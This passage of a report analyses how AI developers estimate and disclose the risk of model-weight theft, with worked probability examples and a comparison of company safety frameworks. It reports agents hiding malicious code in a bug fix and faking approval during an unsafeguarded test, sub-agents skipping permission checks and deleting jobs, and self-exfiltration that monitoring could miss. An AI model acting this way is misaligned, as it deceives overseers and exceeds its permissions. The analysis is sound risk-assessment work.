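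Suppose that 0.2 percent is ten times too low. At 2 percent, the state's row rises to 10 in 10,000 and the total to 13 in 10,000, which is over the limit. Only the guess about what happens to a stolen copy in a foreign government's hands has changed, and no test of the model or the network can settle whether that guess is right.

The total reaches the tolerance when the state's figure is 1.4 percent. The company therefore only needs to decide whether it is confident that the true figure is lower, not choose between 0.2 and 2 percent. If leaks to criminals were the only danger, 1.4 percent would mean a 70 percent chance of a leak. A company that finds this implausible can be fairly comfortable with the result, provided it also has good reason to think that the state wouldn't cause such a disaster itself.

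The same guess affects how the company should spend its security budget. If the guess is 0.2 percent, halving the state's chance of theft would reduce the total by only 0.5 in 10,000, while halving the criminals' chance would reduce it by 1 in 10,000. If the guess is 2 percent, halving the state's chance would reduce the total by 5 in 10,000, which might justify the much greater expense of defending against states.

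If each of the six inputs could be three times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 36 in 10,000. Those extremes require all six errors to be in the same direction, so a Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic picture. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the total exceeds the developer's tolerance. For decisions about releasing a model, NIST suggested leaving a margin between the estimated risk and the tolerance, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. The same precaution makes sense for theft.

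### A published model of harm from hacking

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to quantify harm from AI misuse, and it covers hacking. The paper models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying these four factors gives an expected loss in dollars per year.

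Their most detailed example is ransomware attacks by crime syndicates of about ten people on companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees. In the baseline, the attackers get no useful help from AI.

| Factor | Most likely value | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of syndicates | 10 | Started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks, then narrowed them down by size, target and method |
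| Attempts per syndicate per year | 200 | Weighed three estimates: 150 from staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the successes a group needs to keep going |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Multiplied the chances of nine steps, from breaking in (60%) to encrypting the victim's files (80%) |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Added an average ransom of $165,000 to recovery costs of $650,000 |

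Multiplying the inputs gives an estimate of about $102 million a year, but some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. The number of syndicates, for example, could plausibly be from 1 to 40.

To estimate how AI would change these factors, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons, and then answer again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks. For each task, they estimated what a factor's value would be if attackers had an AI that could complete the task. Each expert gave a most likely figure and a plausible range, and said how sure they were that the range contained the right answer. Forecasters with strong track records led the discussion between the two rounds.

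The researchers then combined the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run drew all its values from a single expert, so if an expert was pessimistic about two factors, the run reflected both. Mixing the experts' answers within a run would have made extreme results look rarer than the experts believed they were.

This took a lot of work, since each expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario and compared their estimates with the human experts'. With the best AI available in autumn 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of the yearly loss ran from about $9 million (5th percentile) to $1.7 billion (95th percentile), a nearly 200-fold range. The human experts were even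 less certain and expected AI to increase the damage by much more.

In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with AI than without it. One was espionage by a top state, probably the scenario closest to what a state thief would do with a stolen model. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled hackers. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out the rare, very costly attacks that raise an average. Because of problems like these, the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

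Their model has no term for theft. They assume attackers already have unrestricted access to the AI, because determined people can still get around the safeguards on most frontier models. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve, which would include the chance of theft. For example, if unrestricted access to a new model would let criminals do an extra $100 million of damage a year, and they could get it only through a theft with a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected damage from theft would be $1 million for each year the advantage lasted.

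*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for access by multiplying a model's expected harm by its exposure, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. Exposure is lower for models with restricted access and can be higher for published weights. On the paper's figures, a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would need an exposure of about 1.5 percent to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

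That percentage is based on the researchers' guesses. They also acknowledge that they are comparing a yearly total for many attacks with a legal limit on the damage from one incident. Their checklist for auditors is more useful for thinking about theft. It includes the security of a model's weights among the things to check before accepting that the model's exposure is low. If a thief posts the weights online, a closely guarded model immediately becomes as exposed as a published one.

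### Scales in words

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), established risk management standards also allow assessors to rate likelihood and severity in words. A common tool is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The assessor rates a risk as, say, "low" on both and looks up the square where the two ratings meet.

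Rating likelihood and harm in words on a grid is quick, and it avoids suggesting that the assessor knows more than they do. But people can agree that a theft is unlikely while one of them means 1 in 20 and another means 1 in 1,000. Defining the words helps, though each one still covers a range. Suppose a developer uses "very low" for chances below 0.1 percent, "low" for 0.1 to 1 percent, and "moderate" for 1 to 10 percent. If it rates both the chance of theft and the chance that a theft leads to harm as "low", the combined chance could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold range within one square of the grid. Words are also hard to add up. A developer with "low" risks from criminals, insiders and states can't tell from the labels whether the total is acceptable.

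A compromise is to describe the harm in words and give its probability as a number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends this while full quantification remains difficult. The worked example above also does this, with a description of what counts as a disaster but no value assigned to each possible one.

### If-then rules and the estimates inside them

AI developers mostly use if-then rules based on capability thresholds, which GovAI preferred to risk estimates. For example, a company might decide that if a model can substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon, its weights need SL3 protection.

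The rule doesn't mention probabilities, and whoever wrote it may not have considered them, but a company that follows it is relying on certain probabilities being low enough. Suppose the company in the worked example is at SL3, where its chances of theft add up to 6.5 percent a year. With a tolerance of 10 in 10,000, SL3 is sufficient only if the average theft has less than about a 1.5 percent chance of leading to serious harm. If the real chance is 5 percent, a company that settles for SL3 is accepting a risk of about 33 in 10,000 a year.

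*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise treats a capability threshold as an implicit risk tolerance, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most outsiders can't work out what tolerance a developer has chosen. Nothing in the rule prompts a change when the hidden numbers change, either. If new AI tools double criminals' chance of getting past SL3, the risk from criminals doubles, but the rule still requires SL3 because the model is no more capable.

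Vague triggers are another weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which is the right concern but leaves open how much uplift is meaningful. Anterola and colleagues propose a more precise trigger for hacking. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model completes the 32-step simulated network attack described in the previous section at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a computing budget fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never finished it.

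The proposed rule is to respond only once the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero, so that a single lucky run doesn't trigger a response. But with the chosen type of interval, even one success in ten puts the lower end at about 0.3 percent, so one lucky run would still trigger a response. This may be sensible caution for a dangerous ability, but it seems stricter than intended.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends breaking thresholds into separate elements and linking them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors leading into it. For theft, the network could include a login system shared by several routes to the weights. If a test found a flaw in that system, the developer could update the probability of theft through every affected route at once.

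Someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. GovAI lists several ways to decide, including borrowing limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying the public, and looking at the risks people already accept. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of industry limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. By the nuclear standard, the company in the worked example has set its tolerance at least ten times too high, and for a harm much worse than a single death.

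### The case against numbers, and the reply

Aviation and nuclear regulators developed their methods over decades and can learn from accidents and near misses. AI developers have no comparable record of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The Meta and Mistral leaks don't give a useful theft rate for a well-defended developer, and there is even less evidence about how often a theft would lead to disaster.

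Without such a record, early estimates have to come mostly from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement. But nuclear experts can consult failure records for pumps and valves. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites the view that machine learning researchers have no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk, so two careful teams could reach very different answers without either making a mistake.

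Numbers can also seem more precise than they are. "4 in 10,000" sounds like a measurement, and a board member who sees it on a slide may never learn that one of the inputs could be ten times too low.

People can also easily adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want. In the version of the example with a total of 13 in 10,000, the company could lower both the state's figures by a fifth, from 5 to 4 percent for theft and from 2 to 1.6 percent for harm. The total would drop to 9.4 in 10,000, just under the limit. Nobody could prove either change wrong, and the managers who made them might believe they were correcting an overly pessimistic first draft.

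Defenders of numbers reply that a developer can't avoid making these judgements by leaving them unstated. A company that trains a powerful model at SL3 is implicitly judging that theft is unlikely enough, or harmless enough, to make this acceptable. An unwritten judgement is based on the same thin evidence and is just as open to wishful thinking, but nobody can check it. An outsider who sees "0.2 percent" can ask where it came from. Murray and colleagues similarly say that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

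This is a good argument for writing the estimates down, but a weaker one for using them to decide whether a project goes ahead. If the plausible range extends well above and below the company's tolerance, the calculation can't show whether the risk is acceptable, even if the company did it openly. As GovAI suggested, the estimates are more useful for setting if-then rules, and they can also show which inputs deserve more research. The numbers are harder to manipulate if the company sets its tolerance before anyone calculates the risk, gets the inputs from people outside the project, and records the reason for each later change.

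### Why the estimate has to come before training

A model's weights exist from the start of training, and developers save copies along the way. A thief could therefore take a nearly finished model before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Better security also takes time to build. If a company learns from its final tests that a model needs SL4, the weights may already have spent months on less secure servers, and deleting them would help only if nobody had already stolen a copy.

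Before a model is built, the developer has to estimate harm from a forecast of what it will be able to do. NIST recommends starting with similar models already tested for dangerous capabilities and predicting how the planned model will compare. The developer should treat the forecast as less certain if the models differ a lot or if the earlier tests were incomplete. NIST warns that a model's size, training data and computing power are only rough guides to its abilities. If the forecast includes a possible significant risk, NIST suggests measuring the model's capabilities periodically during development.

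Risk models like the one by Murray and colleagues could help here, because their experts also estimated harm for AI systems that didn't exist yet. A developer could forecast its next AI model's benchmark score and use the risk model to estimate the expected damage. But the benchmarks need to remain difficult for new AI models. In 2025, the best model completed about 60 percent of the tasks on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the study. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because models could complete about 93 percent of its tasks.

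An average forecast can also mislead. Suppose the company in the worked example is planning its next model. It sees a 70 percent chance that the model will be about as dangerous as the current one, with a theft risk of 4 in 10,000 a year, and a 30 percent chance of a leap in ability that would make every theft five times as likely to lead to serious harm, raising the risk to 20 in 10,000. The average is 8.8 in 10,000, within the tolerance of 10. But if the leap happens, the company will already have the weights on its servers, at twice the risk it was prepared to accept.

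The company could raise its security before training starts, as though the leap were certain. That would be expensive and has a 70 percent chance of being unnecessary. Alternatively, it could test the saved copies during training and pause if one shows the leap. This costs less, but by the time a test reveals the new ability, the company already has a copy worth stealing.

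## What developers publish about theft risk

At least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The leading developers' frameworks rely largely on the if-then rules described in the previous section. Several companies say which attackers their security should stop, and Anthropic also lists in detail the attackers it excludes. These frameworks don't include estimates of how likely a theft is.

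Anthropic has published the most on the subject. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules, and since February 2026 it has also issued Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models together and explain why the company thinks it should keep building them.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger security for the weights. In 2025, a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

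Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic put under ASL-3 protections, although the company hadn't established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for ASL-3, and its policy at the time was to treat such a model as though it had. This is a good rule for theft in particular, because a model's weights can be stolen before testing is finished.

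The security standard is meant to make weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Anthropic lists these attackers as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with ordinary techniques. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws.

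The standard's reason for those two exclusions is that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. So Anthropic was claiming that a state would gain little from stealing Opus 4, not that it would fail to steal it. That is plausible for biological weapons, but it doesn't account for the chance that the state's copy leaks.

To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, justify the request and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Only approved software can run on company devices. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It called this control preliminary and experimental, and hoped eventually to set the limit low enough to make it very difficult to copy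 the weights before anyone noticed.

The standard also anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security. The figure in May 2025 was 5.2 percent, including what Anthropic calls "security-adjacent" roles.

### Insiders and cloud companies

ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines by their access rather than their skill. They have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Among insiders, the standard therefore covers only "basic" ones, who have neither kind of access and would first have to break into those systems. In the invented example earlier, all 40 employees with access to the weights would be sophisticated insiders. The second-person rule makes theft harder for them too, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it makes them unlikely to succeed.

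This exclusion took its present form on 14 May 2025, about a week before Opus 4 came out, and soon became relevant to a dispute about cloud companies. Anthropic's models run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those companies' staff could presumably reach the weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong post, argued that these staff are not Anthropic's insiders in any ordinary sense, so if they stole the weights it would be corporate espionage, which ASL-3 is supposed to stop. The post also considered whether the exclusion for about ten elite groups might cover the cloud companies, and reported that several people thought this highly unlikely.

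Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the May update had put this threat out of scope. On that reading, someone at a cloud company with enough access counts as a sophisticated insider of Anthropic. The critic objected that hundreds of people, many of them outside Anthropic, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, and that a reader of the policy would not guess that it excluded them. The complaint seems fair, because Google both rents computers to Anthropic and competes with it. A reader who sees "corporate espionage teams" on the list of attackers would naturally assume that these include Google's.

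Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. This should lower the chance of theft through a cloud company, but the estimate then depends on how well that company enforces the controls.

### The policy rewrite of February 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards and security kept the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. This was close to what NIST's 2024 draft recommended. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

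Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also cited the US government's slow progress on safety and its prioritizing of competitiveness.

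The reason most relevant to theft is that one company may be unable to provide the security that future models need. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

The SL5 example supports only part of the argument. The strongest security Anthropic recommends for the industry is roughly SL4, which RAND didn't call impossible. The obstacle to SL4 is more likely to be cost and delay, which a company could accept if its competitors did too.

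Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, sets out the two sets of measures side by side:

- For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep up its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry guard against opportunistic theft, and expects to meet this recommendation itself.
- For a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation for the industry is roughly SL4.
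- For a model that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, along with comprehensive logging of its AI development. It again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry.

In the last case, the recommendation is that even teams backed by top states should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. SL4 doesn't quite match that goal, because it isn't meant to stop a top state's highest-priority operations. Under the policy, developers also needn't defend against attackers who are bound by a credible safety regime. A treaty could therefore reduce the security a model needs, though presumably only if the signatories could check that nobody was cheating.

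Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. For theft, this argument is weakest when Anthropic's model is the best in the world, because a thief couldn't get anything as good elsewhere. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this. If Anthropic develops a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.

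By April 2026, Anthropic had started the security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals.

### Where theft appears in the Risk Reports

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers four threats: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. It discusses theft of weights as something that could make another threat worse, not as a separate threat, and describes the security program in an appendix.

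Theft fits most easily into the report's argument about known chemical and biological weapons. That argument covers individuals and small groups with limited resources, and ASL-3 is designed to keep such people away from the weights. The report lists controls against theft alongside filters and user vetting as protections. It rated this risk "very low but not negligible", a rating Anthropic later revised.

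For new kinds of weapons, the attackers are better equipped. They might be a team with expert support, which would also have a better chance of stealing a model. But the only protection the report's summary lists as already in place is continued monitoring of what the models can do. Anthropic relied on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, couldn't yet help a well-resourced group make such weapons. If that was right, stealing Opus 4.6 would have added little to the risk from these weapons, however easy the theft was.

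An argument like this gets weaker as models improve. By August, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought the published tests showed that Mythos 5 helped considerably with biology, and that Anthropic had partly explained this away while also imposing very strict filters. The rating for new weapons remained "low", with substantial uncertainty. If limited capability no longer rules out the danger, the argument for low risk has to depend more on security.

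The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again has an appendix on the security of weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, the appendix says that sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of undisclosed flaws are out of scope, and that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the bar for stopping them. Mowshowitz also reports that the protections remain at ASL-3 and do not cover attacks by states.

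The claim about other developers is hard for Anthropic to know first-hand, but it agrees with the December 2026 security reviews as far as OpenAI is concerned. The justification has changed since 2025. Opus 4's security standard excluded targeted state attacks because states would gain little from the model. Anthropic's February report says that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A reader could conclude from the 2025 standard that theft by a state wouldn't matter much. The 2026 reports don't support that conclusion, and show only that Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to prevent such a theft.

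In the August appendix, Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, according to rud.is. It is using computers from more providers, some with better security than others, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Anthropic also thinks that stolen weights become more attractive as it closes the other routes to an unrestricted model by checking customers more strictly and acting against distillation.

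Hacking is the most obvious use a state would have for a stolen model, but neither report includes it among its four threats. Mowshowitz understands the reasoning, that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd. It is especially odd given that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, while releasing Fable 5 to the public with more filters. According to rud.is, the two models have identical weights. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too, despite Anthropic's limits on who can use it.

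How much the theft would add to misuse risk depends on what other models are available. According to rud.is, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is equally capable. If so, the theft would add little, but in Barry's comparison GLM 5.3 was months behind in hacking.

The report contains evidence of what Mythos 5 can do without its safeguards. In July 2026, the UK's AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the normal safeguards, roughly the conditions a thief would have. The models took 19 separate actions against real targets across ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, rud.is says, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix to an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for the change. Nobody had told it to attack that project. Mainly because of these incidents, Anthropic raised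 its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports.

In the misalignment argument, the model itself could steal the weights. Both reports discuss this "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to outside computers, and Anthropic lists weight security among the measures that could block it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues in the August report that it would probably catch such an escape and limit the damage. He was not convinced that the company could reliably stop future attempts, and saw no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything but quite bad.

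One incident in the report supports his doubts. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. rud.is points out that people noticed only because of the deletions. Copying weights deletes nothing, and although the limits on outgoing data might have caught an attempt, the monitoring of agents would not have. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive machines.

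The August report also gives Anthropic's account of what appears to be the Mythos Preview breach of April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models. Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out, after an outside tip. An estimate of the chance of theft should account for both the two weeks of access and the quick response.

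### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Other companies write less about theft in their frameworks and set different standards for similar dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls for stronger security when a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI. A model reaches the threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied its rules as a precaution. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definite evidence that the model had reached that level.

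The framework describes OpenAI's security practices, such as controlling access and using several layers of defence, but doesn't grade them by the attackers they should stop. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for the "Critical" level, which is above High, and said it would halt development of any model at that level until it had one. This commitment is close to the wording of NIST's 2024 draft. But OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

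Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels, which makes it the easiest to compare with an outside standard. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. A company that did only what the framework recommends would therefore protect a model useful for biological weapons against weaker attackers than Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop.

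The table compares the frameworks. Companies revise them often, so the dates matter.

| Company and version | What calls for stronger security | Attackers it should stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | Most non-state attackers; insiders without access to weights | Targeted state attacks; insiders with access; about ten elite groups |
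| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Doesn't grade attackers | No security standard yet for "Critical" models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capabilities in weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research | Depends on the recommended RAND level, from SL2 to SL4 | Syndicates, insiders and states at SL2 |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Says security for critical-risk models needs more work |
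| Meta, February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk in hacking or chemical and biological weapons | Doesn't grade attackers | Protects critical-risk models only as far as feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | Applies one standard to its critical model information | Motivated non-state attackers | States |

Meta's condition is the loosest, because a company could judge almost any expensive measure commercially impracticable. xAI's sentence about non-state attackers is simpler than Anthropic's long list, but the two companies promise roughly the same thing. xAI gives much less detail about how it achieves this.

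### The missing estimate

None of the frameworks in the table gives a probability of theft. The appendix on weights in Anthropic's February report describes ten controls and names the attackers they should stop, but doesn't estimate how likely each is to succeed. "Highly protected" could mean a 1 percent chance of theft per year or a 0.01 percent chance. The overall ratings don't help much, because each covers a whole threat and doesn't separate out the chance of theft. Mowshowitz adds that "very low", "low" and "medium" don't have strict definitions.

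Anthropic doesn't avoid numbers altogether. For new kinds of biological weapons, Mowshowitz reports, the August document gives three ranges: a 1 to 10 percent chance that each threat actor makes an attempt, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The totals it discusses run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The figures fit together if there are about ten such actors:

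10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50

Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure is too low, particularly given the history of accidents. But theft is easy to add to a calculation in this form. Using the high figures, if one of the ten actors steals a model that raises its chance of success from 10 to 30 percent, that actor's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6 percent per decade, and the total rises from 2 to 2.4 percent. If the chance of that theft is 1 in 4, theft adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected total, or 1 in 1,000 per decade. The 30 percent and the 1 in 4 are invented, and Anthropic is much better placed than an outsider to replace them.

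Anthropic's reporting on distillation also shows that it could be more specific about theft. According to rud.is, the August report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on high-risk tests. To measure its defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced what a copycat would gain in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The equivalent for theft would be to report how close hired attackers got to the weights and how long they took.

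The documents also contain little about what would happen if the attackers they exclude stole the weights. The 2025 standard at least raised the question of whether a state would gain from the model. The February appendix lists state attackers as out of scope and then covers the controls. It doesn't discuss what a state would do with the weights, whether they might leak again, or how Anthropic would respond.

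Leaving an attacker out of a risk estimate has the same effect as assuming that it adds no risk. If the company in the previous section's worked example counted only criminals, because they were the only attackers its security was meant to stop, it would report a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year whether the full total was 4 in 10,000 or, in the more pessimistic version, 13. It makes sense to exclude states, the attackers most likely to succeed, when describing what a set of defences can do, but not when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

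Anthropic's policy has a similar gap in which models it covers. It requires a Risk Report to cover an unreleased model if the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. It doesn't require a report to cover an internal model just because its theft would be more dangerous, for example if the model is better at biology or never refuses requests. Anthropic did include Model 2 in August. It told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and these could be as useful to a thief as released models.

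### The dispute over disclosure

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their security. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove text from a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, protect people's privacy, or withhold information someone could use to cause harm. The company promises to mark each cut and try to give a brief reason. In 2025, Anthropic also declined to describe the weapons threats it took most seriously, in case a description encouraged someone to carry one out.

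The August report withholds more about weights than the February one appears to. In February, only the rule requiring a second person's approval carried a note that Anthropic had removed some text. In August, according to rud.is, Anthropic removed caveats about six of its ten controls and didn't identify which six. A reader knows that the company limits outgoing data, restricts software and divides up its network, and that most of the ten controls have some weakness, but can't judge whether the weaknesses are minor exceptions or ways around the whole system.

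Anthropic withheld the weaknesses in its monitoring of agents to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data, since a model that had read about a gap could use it. According to rud.is, this was reasonable but still a notable loss of transparency. The same reasoning would apply to a description of how to get at the weights.

The critics don't all want more technical detail. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing embarrassing failures it could have kept to itself. He objected mainly to the level of security, because he thought the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 was not enough for it. The LessWrong post's complaint was about the scope of ASL-3, and Anthropic could have answered it in 2025 with one sentence saying that ASL-3 doesn't cover people at cloud companies who have access to the weights. Attackers would have learned very little from that,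 because those people already know what access they have.

A probability of theft would also reveal less than a list of weaknesses. If Anthropic published an estimate that the chance of a state stealing its weights was between 5 and 30 percent a year, a foreign agency would learn nothing about how to steal them. The figure might encourage an agency that had assumed theft was impossible, but Anthropic has already said publicly that it doesn't claim to stop such attackers. Customers, investors and competitors would probably react more strongly than spies, which may be a better explanation for the absence of numbers. Another possible explanation is that the company has no estimate it trusts.

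Outside reviewers could check the details without publishing them. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers see a nearly unredacted Risk Report and then publish their opinion of its reasoning and redactions. But the policy requires a review only when the public version omits important information and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model's high value to a thief wouldn't be enough to trigger a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review since April 2026. Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

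At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The employees who receive the full text can tell whether the six missing caveats are serious. But many of them have a financial stake in the company, and outside readers cannot learn what they concluded.

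## When and how often to revisit the estimate

An estimate of theft risk goes out of date as the models, defences and attackers change. How soon a developer should redo it depends on how fast the risk is growing, how close the risk is to the developer's tolerance, and how long the developer would need to reduce it. In its 2024 draft, NIST asked developers to revisit the estimate periodically but did not name an interval. Intervals set by law range from three months to a year. A simple calculation suggests that a year is far too long for a developer whose models are improving quickly.

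### Why estimates go out of date

The risk from each class of attacker is the chance of theft (T) multiplied by the chance that a theft leads to serious harm (H). Different events raise or lower T and H.

| Change | What it affects | Usual effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains a better model | H, and also T because more attackers want it | Up |
| Users find new ways to draw out a model's abilities | H | Up |
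| Attackers get better tools | T | Up |
| Staff, suppliers and computer systems change | T | Either way |
| The developer improves its security | T | Down |
| Software companies and other likely victims improve their defences | H | Down |
| Open-weight models catch up | Marginal H, and also T because fewer attackers need to steal | Down |

A better model can quickly make an estimate obsolete. When Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, its best model was Claude Opus 4.6. By April it had Mythos Preview, and Mowshowitz describes the improvement as several release cycles' worth. A theft in April would have been much more serious than one in February, even if Anthropic's security had stayed the same.

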